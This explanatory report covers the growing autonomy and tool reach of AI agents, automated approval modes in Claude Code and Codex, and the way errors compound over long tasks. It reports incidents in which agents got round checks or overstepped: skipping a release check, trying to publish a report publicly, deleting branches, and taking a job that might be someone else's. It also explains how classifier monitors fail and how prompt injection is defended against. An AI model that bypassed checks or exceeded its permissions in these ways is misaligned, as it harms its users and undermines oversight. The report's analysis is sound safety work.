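# AI agents' growing autonomy, tool reach and deployment scale, and the risk of consequential actions

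## AI agents, consequential actions and blast radius

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, choosing each step based on the results of the previous one. For example, an agent with a mail tool can send an email that a chatbot could only draft. Most current agents run on large language models, the text-generating models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and process documents, and some companies let them move money.

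Since 2024, AI agents have been working longer without a person approving each step and have gained access to more outside systems, and many more of them now run at once. These changes make agents more useful, but also give them more opportunities to take a wrong action and increase the damage one can do. How much the danger has grown is disputed, partly because people discussing "autonomous" agents often confuse how independently an agent works with how much it can affect.

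### The agent loop

Suppose an employee asks an AI agent to process this month's invoice from the stationery supplier. The model produces only text, so it cannot open a mailbox or pay anyone itself. Instead, it writes a request to call a tool, such as a mailbox search for the supplier's name. Software around the model runs the search and adds the result to the model's input. The model reads the invoice and requests the matching purchase order. Its next call may pay the invoice if the amounts agree, or send the employee a question if they differ. The cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer instead of a tool call.

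*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for Australia's AI Safety Institute, describes this cycle as plan, act, observe, repeat, and does not count a system without it as an agent. ("Plan" here means only that the output looks like what a person would write when planning.) *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, defines an agent more loosely, as any AI system with tools that let it take actions. The loop matters for risk because nobody writes out the steps beforehand. Each result, including error messages and whatever a supplier wrote in an email, affects the choice of the next step.

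The harness is the software that runs the loop and connects the model to its instructions, its tools and the environment where its commands execute. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* uses the term this way for Codex, the company's coding agent. A harness can also include checkpoints where it waits for a person's approval, but it does not by itself confine the agent. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise*, an August 2026 guide for corporate security teams, warns that isolation depends on the execution environment and the controls around it.

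In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) sorted 177,436 tools by what they let an agent do. All were published through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a fast-growing open standard for connecting agents to outside tools. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the model, for example by editing files, sending emails or steering drones. An agent without action tools can still mislead its user with a mistake, but it cannot act on that mistake itself.

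Many tools also need a credential, a password, key or token that proves the right to use a system. In Stein's example, ChatGPT can access a user's Google Drive through a dedicated Drive tool, a browser tool plus the user's Google login, or a code-execution tool plus the right tokens. All three routes reach the same files, but a browser with the user's Google login gives access to much more than Drive.

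### Autonomy, tool reach and deployment scale

Autonomy is how much an agent does without a person directing or approving its steps. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats it as the developer's decision, separate from the model's capability. The paper defines five levels, named after the user's role. At the lowest level, the user is an operator who does the planning and calls on the agent for help. As autonomy increases, the user becomes a collaborator, then a consultant, then an approver, and finally only an observer.

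This scheme is one of several, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, found no standard way to classify or measure an agent's autonomy. Most evaluations still rely on capability benchmarks, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and metrics. These benchmarks measure how well an agent finishes a task but give little indication of how often it stops to ask for human input.

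Tool reach is the set of systems an agent can read or change with its tools and credentials. Stein calls it the action space. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) calls it agency, and includes both the information an agent can see and the things it can change. Deployment scale is the number of agents running and the number of actions they take.

An agent's autonomy and the reach of its tools can vary separately. Feng and colleagues imagine an agent whose only tool is a calculator, which runs in the background all day and processes large volumes of sums without supervision. It is highly autonomous but can act on almost nothing. They contrast it with an agent that has many tools but keeps asking its user for feedback.

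Commercial products build the same separation into their settings. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that in Codex, a "sandbox mode" determines what the agent can technically do, such as where it can write files and whether it can use the network, while an "approval policy" determines when it must ask. Neither setting changes the model. One configuration, for automated pipelines, lets Codex only read files and never ask for approval. Another, which OpenAI marks as not recommended, removes both the sandbox and the approvals. OpenAI presents the sandbox as what makes unsupervised work acceptable, since the agent can keep working inside it without unrestricted access to the machine.

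Usage data show a similar spread. Anthropic had Claude rate 998,481 tool calls from its public API for risk and autonomy, each from 1 to 10, and averaged the ratings over groups of similar actions. Retrieving patients' medical records scored 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy, while routine system health checks scored 1.1 for risk and 8.0 for autonomy. These are a model's estimates from limited context, Anthropic suspects that many of the riskiest calls were tests, and risk is only a rough stand-in for tool reach. I would not rely on the exact scores, but the calls clearly include both closely directed work on sensitive systems and loosely directed work on harmless ones.

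Independent settings can still change together in practice. OpenAI points out in its guide that an agent that takes on broader tasks or more autonomy may need additional credentials.

### What makes an action consequential

A consequential action is one whose effects are costly, regulated or hard to reverse. Much of what an agent does, such as running a search or writing a draft that somebody will revise, hardly matters if it goes wrong. OpenAI counts as consequential any changes to production systems (the live ones that customers depend on), movements of sensitive data, and significant external or financial actions. Stein cites agents that have already deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records. The deletion at the software company PocketOS is another example.

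Agents' actions can also have consequences for individuals. In September 2026 Muse, an agent from Meta, accepted a $600 offer for a keyboard that the technology reviewer Matt Robb was selling, and gave the buyer his pickup address, as Mint reported in *From OpenAI to Meta Muse, AI agents are making decisions without humans*. Robb had set a permission to "Always" but assumed that Muse would still ask before accepting an offer. Meta denied any breach of its privacy controls and promised a clearer prompt.

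How serious an action is depends on its context as well as on what it does. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a framework for testing whether agents take account of risk, separates an action's intrinsic harm from the number of things it touches, the vulnerability of whoever bears the harm, the other systems that rely on the affected part, whether the action can be stopped beforehand, and whether it can be undone afterwards. Deleting a configuration file touches only one file, but if forty services read it, the harm comes through that dependency. An action may also be only partly reversible. A backup may restore every record in a hospital's booking system by the evening, but the patients who went home that morning will still have missed their appointments.

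Stein had so many tools to assess that he needed a coarser measure. He scored each tool by the occupation it supports, using a 0–100 rating of how much that occupation's decisions matter, and classed tools scoring above 75 as high-stakes. This works for tracking a market, but it cannot distinguish a harmless use of a tool from a disastrous use of the same tool.

### Reach, blast radius and completed effect

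OpenAI gives security teams three terms for sizing up an agent before deployment:

- The *reachable surface* is everything within the agent's range: what it can read, what it can do and where it can send things.
- The *effective blast radius* is the harm still possible once enforced controls have done their work.
- The *maximum completed effect* is the weightiest result the agent can bring about by itself, up to the point where someone or something else has to decide.

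The guide's main example is an invoice agent similar to the one above. It notices that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse and tries to renew it to keep processing invoices. The vendor may be on the approved list and the amount under the limit, but renewing means signing a contract, and nobody gave the agent that job. An employee would recognise a new commitment and refer it to a manager, and conventional software would stop because a renewal matches none of its rules. The agent may infer that the renewal helps with its task and attempt the payment, which would pass every technical check.

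Suppose the company caps each payment at $500. The payment system stays on the agent's reachable surface, but the effective blast radius shrinks. The maximum completed effect is still a signed contract, because the agent can sign one without anyone else's approval. If the company requires separate approval for new commitments, the most the agent can do by that route is request a renewal, while routine invoices go through as before.

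An agent that only reads can still disclose sensitive data, and a disclosure cannot always be undone. OpenAI's guide gives the example of an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies, with a person approving each reply before it goes out. That approval does not protect the sensitive records the agent has already read, which could leave by another permitted path, such as the text of a web search. When the harness runs on a company's own machines and the model runs elsewhere, tool results may also go to the model provider as part of ordinary operation.

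Nagaraj and Lee (2026) conclude in the preliminary paper *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* that only prevention works against irreversible harm, and that detection and recovery cannot replace it. Both are Federal Reserve economists writing in their own names. A bank can hold capital against bad loans because money can cover the loss later, but no reserve can make a copied dataset secret again. Their proof assumes that review cannot intercept the irreversible action. That assumption fails where a person actually checks every outgoing message before it is sent, and I would count that check as prevention.

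### A formula for expected harm

Multiplying the pieces gives a rough total:

H = N × a × c × e × m × s

H is the expected harm over some period, here a day. The values below are invented for easy arithmetic.

| Factor | Meaning | Invented value | Trend that mainly moves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | Agents running | 1,000 | Deployment scale |
| a | Actions per agent per day | 100 | Autonomy |
| c | Share of actions that are consequential | 1% | Tool reach |
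| e | Chance that such an action is wrong | 1% | None directly; depends on model and task |
| m | Chance that no check stops it | 10% | Autonomy |
| s | Average harm when one gets through | $5,000 | Tool reach |

In this example, a thousand agents take 100,000 actions a day, of which 1,000 are consequential. Ten of those are wrong. Checks stop nine and one gets through, for an expected harm of $5,000 a day. The assumed 1% share of consequential actions (c) is at least plausible. Anthropic classed 0.8% of the tool calls in its sample as apparently irreversible, though that category is narrower than consequential actions.

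If the company stops approving individual steps, so that each agent takes 200 actions a day and half of the wrong ones get past the remaining checks, expected harm rises tenfold, to $50,000 a day. If it instead widens the agents' access from the original setup, so that 5% of actions are consequential and the average harm is $20,000, the total is $100,000. Ten times as many agents, with nothing else changed, gives $50,000. All three changes together give $10 million a day, 2,000 times the original figure, though no single factor rose more than tenfold. A model that takes half as many wrong consequential actions halves the total, and a good enough check can cancel a large increase in another factor.

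The formula is only approximate because its factors can depend on one another. Anthropic notes that approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. As a result, a and m tend to rise together. Attacks make the factors more strongly dependent. Suppose that on 99 days in 100 a consequential action has a 1% chance of being wrong and a 10% chance of slipping through, and that on the remaining day an attacker raises those figures to 50% and 80%. The true average chance that an action is both wrong and unstopped is about 0.5%, roughly three times the 0.16% obtained by multiplying the two long-run averages.

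Nagaraj and Lee reach the same conclusion with fewer factors. They adapt the formula banks use for expected loan losses, multiplying the probability of a harmful action by its severity and its blast radius. One attack can induce harmful actions, suppress their detection and extend the agent's privileges, so all three factors rise together. In their simulation, the true expected loss was 2.1 times the product of the three factors' averages. They chose the parameters for illustration, so the direction of the error is more informative than its size.

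They also object to putting harm into a single number, because there is no defensible way to convert an exposed customer record into dollars, and any value of s involves a judgement of that kind. An average also doesn't show how the harm is spread over time. An expected loss of $5,000 a day could describe either a company that loses $5,000 every day or one that loses nothing for a year and then $1.8 million in an afternoon.

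## From step-by-step approval to automated approval

The shift from people to software checking an AI's work is clearest in coding tools. In 2021, a programmer decided whether to keep each piece of code that an AI tool suggested. Since August 2026, a second model has decided by default which risky commands may run in new sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on individual and team plans. This change affects both the number of actions an agent takes in a day (a) and the chance that no check stops a wrong one (m), which are two factors in the formula for expected harm.

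### What the user does at each level of autonomy

Scales of automation are older than AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) describes the ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely, then adopts the five user roles defined by Feng, McDonald and Zhang.

Feng and colleagues illustrate the five user roles with the same agent, model and tools, and the same request for help understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out. An operator might ask the agent only for a search query or a summary. A collaborator edits the plan with the agent, keeps some of the work and can take over the rest at any time. When the user is a consultant, the agent plans and carries out the work, pausing to ask about preferences or for expert knowledge. An approver only has to respond when the agent meets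 an obstacle, such as a login page, or reaches an action the approver listed beforehand. An observer gets an activity log and an emergency off-switch.

Two users in the same role may pay very different amounts of attention. Feng and colleagues worry that approvers will come to approve requests without properly reviewing them. They also point out that an agent that needs only a simple approval to do something dangerous is about as risky as one that needs none.

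### From code completion to auto-approve

GitHub (2021) announced Copilot on 29 June 2021 as a "pair programmer" that suggested whole lines or functions of code. The suggestions were text in an editor and did nothing until the programmer accepted and ran them. Feng and colleagues place copilots at the operator level.

GitHub (2025) released a preview of Copilot's agent mode on 6 February 2025. The agent could search a project, edit files and check them for errors by itself, but GitHub specified that it ran terminal commands "with your permission". A terminal command is a typed instruction to the operating system, and it can do things like delete a folder. The user therefore had to approve each command, but not each edit. This role is closest to Feng's approver, although Feng's approver gets far fewer requests than someone who must confirm every command.

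Auto-approve, the setting that lets an agent act without asking about each step, already existed by then. Cursor (2024), the maker of a rival code editor, added a "Yolo Mode" on 17 December 2024 that let the agent run terminal commands automatically. Claude Code has an equivalent option, which Anthropic named "dangerously skip permissions". In spring 2026 GitHub (2026) previewed Autopilot, in which agents "approve their own actions" and retry after errors until the task is complete. In practice, the harness runs the commands the model requests without anyone approving them. According to *Manage approvals and permissions*, a guide to Microsoft's code editor VS Code, Autopilot also answers the agent's questions to the user if they would hold up the work.

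At this stage the user is nearly an observer in Feng's sense. But Feng's observer can only switch the agent off, while someone running Claude Code on auto-approve can also interrupt it and give it new instructions. This difference helps explain why *Defining AI Agents* could still say in September 2026 that fully autonomous agents were not yet in operation.

### How people used the choice

Anthropic's February 2026 study measured how much independence users gave Claude Code. One measure was the length of a turn, the time from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then declined somewhat. Anthropic guesses that newcomers may have changed the mix of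 users, since the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and that people may have returned from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work.

Almost all of the growth was in these extreme cases. Nearly every percentile below the 99th stayed stable, so the study does not show that ordinary sessions became much more independent. Time is also an imperfect measure of autonomy, because a faster model finishes the same work sooner, and an agent that splits a job among subagents (helper agents it starts itself) can take more actions in less time.

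People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share exceeded 40%. Anthropic interprets this as a gradual build-up of trust. But the data cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study came out on 18 February must have averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing than others to auto-approve from the start.

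Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that experienced users had moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when needed. The reasons for interrupting only partly support this interpretation. In 32% of cases the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Interruption is also less effective against fast errors. A person can stop an agent ten minutes into a misguided rewrite, but a command that deletes a database may finish before anyone has read it.

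Claude also limited its own independence by stopping to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches, which accounted for 35% of its stops, while only 11% were to request approval or confirmation before an action. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

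The study also looked for safeguards outside Claude Code, in its sample of nearly a million API tool calls. About 80% of the calls came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a required approval, and 73% seemed to involve a person in some way. Human involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex. About 8,000 calls, or 0.8%, appeared irreversible.

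Claude also assigned these labels, and Anthropic's manual checks found that it sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. The company therefore treats the figures for human involvement as upper bounds. The figures could also be too low, because a customer's staff may review an agent's work later, outside the API traffic. The sample comes from a single provider and gives extra weight to agents that make many calls.

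### The deployment overhang

Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. The longest turns grew steadily, without the jumps at new model releases that one would expect if capability alone drove the growth. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic also cites the research organisation METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person nearly five hours, but warns that task difficulty and running time are not directly comparable.

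If the overhang exists, people could plausibly give agents much more independence without waiting for a better model. But Anthropic's evidence is about how often agents complete their tasks, again as judged by Claude, and a success rate doesn't measure how much harm the failures do. An agent that succeeds at nine tasks in ten may be ready to draft code unattended but unfit to manage a payroll. Software is also unusually easy to test, and Anthropic acknowledges that trust may develop more slowly in law, medicine or finance.

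### Standing permissions in users' settings

Users can also reduce oversight gradually, by writing rules that approve whole classes of commands in advance. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one such rule for the shell, the program that runs terminal commands. The share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed altogether.

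Many of these rules are broader than they look. For example, an agent allowed to run any Python program can write one that deletes files or sends them elsewhere, then run it without asking. Anthropic says that 43% had rules of this kind and 5% allowed any shell command, but it doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those who had written rules. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's staff allowed every command beginning with "python". One settings file gave Codex standing permission to start another copy of Codex with its checks turned off.

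The February study tracked auto-approval by how experienced users were, while the June data record how sessions began, so the 25% figure cannot show whether auto-approval rose or fell in between.

Claude Code's users approved 97% of the prompts asking permission to run an individual action. That alone does not prove carelessness, since most of the commands an agent proposes are harmless. But Anthropic also reports that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. Some of that difference is natural, because a plan gives people more to disagree with. Still, users were clearly willing to refuse Claude when something held their attention.

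### How auto mode handles an action

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) presents auto mode as a middle course between constant approval prompts and no checks. A second language model, used as a classifier, allows or blocks proposed actions in place of the user.

The classifier does not review file reads and searches, which change nothing, or edits inside the project folder, which the user can inspect later through version control. Narrow allow-rules still apply, but auto mode suspends broad ones, such as permission to run any Python program, because they would let the most dangerous commands bypass the classifier.

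Most shell commands, web requests, calls to outside tools and file changes elsewhere on the machine go to the classifier. It first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, with instructions to err towards blocking. If it flags the action, the same model reviews it again, this time reasoning at length.

One of Anthropic's examples, adapted from an internal incident, starts with a user asking the agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are separate lines of work on the same code, and copies may exist both on the user's machine and on a shared server. The agent lists the branches on the server, picks out those that look old and issues a command to delete them. Auto mode would block the deletion, because it is irreversible and the user may have meant only the local copies. The agent then receives a reason for the refusal and an instruction to find a safer way without trying to get around the block.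 It can then delete only the local branches or ask the user.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands, but not Claude's explanations or the results of earlier tool calls. Anthropic removed the explanations so that they could not sway the classifier toward a bad decision. Leaving out tool results protects the classifier from prompt injection, in which text planted in a file or web page makes the agent follow someone else's instructions. A separate filter looks for such text and adds a warning before Claude reads it. With this design, the classifier sometimes lacks useful context. For example, if the agent cancels "job abc123", the classifier cannot tell whether that ID came from a real list or Claude made it up.

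If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. When it runs as part of a script, with nobody to ask, it shuts down instead.

In Anthropic's first results, adding the second pass meant that fewer harmless actions were blocked but more dangerous ones got through. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, the quick pass alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while the two passes together blocked only 0.4%. But on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted, the share of dangerous actions that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%, which in such a small sample is about nine actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, a user had asked Claude to "clean up the PR"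 (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes), and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history.

OpenAI released a similar feature for Codex, called Auto-review, in April 2026. Codex works freely inside its sandbox, and a separate agent reviews only its requests to act outside it. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", since the sandbox stays the same size. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, and the reviewer approved another 713. It refused the remaining seven. Codex found another way in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in three. With manual approval, all 720 requests to leave the sandbox would have interrupted someone.

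Microsoft's version, Assisted permissions, leaves more decisions to the user. When the reviewing model does not approve an action, VS Code asks the user, whereas Claude Code first sends the refusal back to the agent.

Claude Code still offers several other settings, which Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes. The main ones are:

| Mode | What runs without asking the user | Who decides about the rest |
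|---|---|---|
| Manual | File reads in the working folders and a few other harmless actions | The user |
| Accept edits | Also file edits and common file commands | The user |
| Auto | Everything that passes the automatic checks | The classifier, then the user after repeated blocks |
| Don't ask | File reads and tools approved in advance | Nobody; Claude Code refuses almost all of it |
| Bypass permissions | Almost everything | Nobody |

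Even in the last mode, Claude Code enforces any rules that forbid particular actions. It also asks before deleting certain critical folders, unless the user turns that prompt off.

### How auto mode became the default

Auto mode began in March 2026 as a research preview for customers on Team plans, according to The Decoder's *Claude Code's new Auto Mode tries to balance safety and speed*. On 7 August Anthropic announced that it would become the default, and from 14 August new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans started in it. People who had already chosen another default might see one prompt offering to switch. Enterprise customers and those who reached Claude through the API or a cloud provider still had to turn it on themselves, which gave their administrators time to review the change. On 22 October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week in most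 Claude apps on the same three plans, extending it beyond programming. Anthropic's documentation now lists auto mode as the built-in starting mode for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions in recent versions of Claude Code, whatever the plan.

Anthropic justified the August change largely with safety tests, including one in which auto mode blocked far more dangerous commands than human testers did. It also made the commercial argument that Team and Enterprise users who used auto mode produced about 25% more pull requests. Because they chose the feature themselves, however, they may already have been more productive.

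Whether auto mode makes a user safer depends on what it replaces. It adds a check for someone who used to bypass them all, but for someone who used to read every command carefully, it substitutes a model's judgement for their own, which Anthropic admits is "arguably a regression". The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Auto mode also makes it practical to leave an agent running for hours. The agent then takes more actions, so more wrong ones could get through even if auto mode stops a larger share of them.

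### Companies that withhold independent authority

Surveys of businesses, by contrast, suggest a shift back towards human review. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports on two surveys by the technology site VentureBeat. In July 2026, 75% of respondents at organisations with autonomous agents said that they already let some changes reach production on automated test results alone, or were building towards this within a year. In August, the figure was 56%, and the share who expected to keep human review for the foreseeable future had risen from 20% to 42%.

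The August figure combines the 32% who already allowed unreviewed changes, and only for certain low-risk agents or changes, with the 24% who were building towards it. A fall in the total could therefore mean that firms had dropped their plans without withdrawing any authority from agents already at work. VentureBeat's August sample was also small, with 140 respondents, of whom about 118 worked at organisations with autonomous agents. They were self-selected readers and panel members, not the same people who had answered in July. More of them were final decision-makers on AI purchases, but this does not explain the drop, since the figure among such decision-makers alone fell from 88% to 61%. An earlier round of the survey, republished by Machine Learning Times, had put the overall figure at about two-thirds, so July may have been unusually high.

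A larger survey by Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), an Indian IT company, covered more than 1,300 executives in 25 countries. Only 10% of organisations let agents make decisions across several business functions without a person's agreement, according to the Russian trade publication Sostav. The other 90% would include a company that let an agent act unsupervised in only one function, such as issuing refunds.

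PYMNTS's *51% of Executives Say Internal Barriers Hold AI Back More Than Technology* found even more caution at large American companies. Although 89% used agentic AI, 78% would limit agents to reading company directories. Only 20% would let agents complete tasks with approval or act independently, so the share that would accept full independence must be smaller. These figures cover what executives would permit, which may differ from what their staff already do. The published summary gives no sample size.

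This caution dates back to at least July 2025, when 43% of 603 business and technology leaders told Harvard Business Review Analytic Services that they trusted agents only with limited or routine operational tasks (Fortune, 2025). Workato and Amazon Web Services, which sell automation and cloud services, sponsored the survey.

These answers are consistent with the data from Claude Code. The surveys asked managers about company policy, often for customer service or finance, while the usage data record what individual programmers did at their own machines. A firm can require a person to approve every release while its programmers let agents run any command during development. The release approval gives some protection against bad code reaching customers, but none against an agent deleting something while it writes the code.

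Employers can close part of this gap by taking the choice away from individuals. GitHub's *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls* (2026) announced in June that administrators could stop Copilot users from skipping permission prompts. Gusto, a customer Anthropic cites, adopted auto mode because constant prompts were pushing its engineers to bypass the checks. Auto mode's classifier has since refused at least one action in about 10% of Gusto's sessions.

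## How errors build up when no person checks each step

An agent that works for hours without asking for approval can take hundreds of steps, so even a small chance of error at each step matters. How much it matters depends partly on how often the agent repairs its own mistakes and how many a person approving each step would have caught.

### The arithmetic of independent errors

Suppose an agent has a chance p of making an error at each step, and an error at one step has no effect on any other. It gets a single step right with probability 1 − p, and n steps in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one error is what remains:

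P(at least one error) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 1% and n = 100, (0.99)^100 is about 0.37, so about 63% of runs contain at least one error.

| Error chance per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 99% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

To keep the chance of any error in a 100-step run below 5%, the agent could go wrong only about once in 2,000 steps.

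The expected number of errors is n × p. With a 1% chance of error at each step, that is one error in a 100-step run and ten in a 1,000-step run. The chance of at least one error can't go above 100%, but the expected number keeps growing with the length of the run. The formula for expected harm, H, uses the expected number of errors because ten wrong payments cost more than one.

### Errors that agents repair and errors they build on

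Real agents' errors are not independent, which can make the overall risk lower or higher than calculated. A coding agent may write a faulty function, run the tests, read the error message and fix the fault. If it repairs nine in ten errors before they matter, the effective error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the 63% risk falls to about 10%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a paper from METR, attributes agents' growing ability to complete long tasks mainly to their becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes.

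But an agent can only repair an error that it can detect and undo. A payment to the wrong supplier may return the same confirmation as a payment to the right one. If the invoice agent confuses two suppliers with similar names at its third step, it may then match the amounts, update the ledger and schedule the payment without another mistake, and all of that work will be wrong. In a similar case that Anthropic recorded internally, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched a computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it could have belonged to somebody else.

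Errors that depend on one another in this way cluster. If one run in 100 starts from a false assumption that spoils all 100 steps, and the other 99 runs have no errors, the average error rate is still 1% per step, but only 1% of runs contain an error, not 63%. The average is also still one error per run, because the bad run contains 100.

### Time horizons and the constant-hazard model

METR measures how agents' reliability falls as tasks get longer. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and has an agent attempt each task several times. It then fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to the time a task takes a person. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is where it crosses 80%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon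 describes the difficulty of the task, not how long an agent can work alone. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple model of these results. Its only assumption is a constant hazard, meaning that the agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time, however far into the task it is. This is the independent-error formula with a minute as the step. Success then decays like a radioactive isotope, with the 50% horizon T50 as the half-life:

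P(success on a task of length t) = 0.5^(t / T50)

Setting the success rate to 80% gives t = T50 × ln(0.8) / ln(0.5), or about 0.32 × T50. As a rough check, an agent with an 80% chance of completing each of three equal stretches has about a 51% chance of completing all three. Ord pointed out that this pattern would arise if a task were a chain of subtasks, failing any subtask meant failing the task, and agents were poor at recovering from mistakes. The model fitted METR's early data about as well as METR's own curve, with one fewer parameter. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% and 80% horizons were 59 and 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough to 0.32 given the noise.

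The constant-hazard model fits Claude Opus 4.5 much less well. On METR's original set of tasks, its 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, so a constant hazard predicts an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes. METR's figure was 27 minutes, about the same as for older models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. For 27-minute tasks, a constant hazard predicts a success rate of about 94%, compared with 80% on METR's curve. For tasks of nearly ten hours, it predicts 25%, compared with about 40% on METR's curve. Opus 4.5 was therefore less reliable on short tasks, and more reliable on long ones, than its 50% horizon suggested.

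One explanation is that the hazard falls as a task goes on, so an agent that survives the early stages becomes less likely to fail. Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard model in survival analysis whose shape parameter is 1 for a constant hazard and below 1 for a falling one. The parameter was below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people. Hamilton took the lower human value as a sign that people are better at correcting errors. Because of this result, Ord abandoned the constant hazard in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). He remained puzzled by Opus 4.5, however, because its shape parameter was similar to that of other models and did not explain its unusually wide gap.

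The same curve can also arise when the hazard stays constant within each task. If an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and 100 hours on the rest, it succeeds at 75% of one-hour tasks, 52% of four-hour tasks and 47% of eight-hour tasks. The hazard appears to fall steeply because the agent has already failed almost all of the harder tasks by the four-hour mark. Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that any curve of METR's type with an 80% horizon no more than a quarter of its 50% horizon could come from a mixture of tasks with constant hazards. For Opus 4.5, the ratio is 0.09. METR's data also show that tasks of similar length differ a great deal. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results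 on the rest.

Zhao then used METR's repeated runs to test whether the hazard rises or falls during a task. For five leading models in the original data, including Opus 4.5, runs of the same task agreed so often that the hazard would have to rise as the task went on, as it would if errors compounded. This inference depends on assumptions that the data cannot verify, including that a long task behaves like a continuation of a short one. The evidence is also weaker in METR's newer task set, where the pattern disappeared for all ten leading models when Zhao kept only tasks that people had been timed on. An experiment that ran the same task at several lengths would test this better than fitting another curve.

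Part of the gap may come from the curve fitting. METR's curve has only two parameters, so unexpected failures on very easy tasks flatten the whole curve, lowering the 80% horizon and raising the 50% horizon. In a March analysis of its modelling choices, METR (2026) replaced all of Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes with successes. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. The estimates are also imprecise. In a January note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) gave a 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5's 50% horizon of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Taken alone, the bottom of that range would lower the constant-hazard prediction for the 80% horizon to 35 minutes.

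A long 50% horizon is poor evidence that an agent is safe to leave alone with short, important jobs, which may need 99% reliability or more. For Opus 4.5, assuming a constant hazard rate gives a 99% horizon of about four minutes, while extending METR's curve gives about seven seconds, and neither figure is usable. METR estimated in its January note that measuring 99% horizons would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task lengths. Its entire current set has 228.

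### Failing a task and doing harm

A time horizon also measures something different from e, the chance that a consequential action is wrong. When an agent fails one of METR's tasks, the result is usually a program that does not work, not lost data. An agent also fails the task if it safely stops halfway to ask for help.

An agent can also do harm while trying to complete its task. In one of Anthropic's internal incidents, Claude couldn't upload a report to a company drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. Anthropic says that auto mode blocked the attempt. In another incident, a software release failed a preliminary check, and the agent tried again with an option that skipped the check. In both cases the agent was adapting to a setback, the same ability that lets agents complete longer tasks.

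*From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether an agent establishes the facts that justify an action before it acts. In the main example, an agent asked to refund a duplicate charge must first confirm which charge is the duplicate, that it qualifies for a refund, and the amount. Looking up a different charge for the same amount does not count, even if the refund turns out to be correct.

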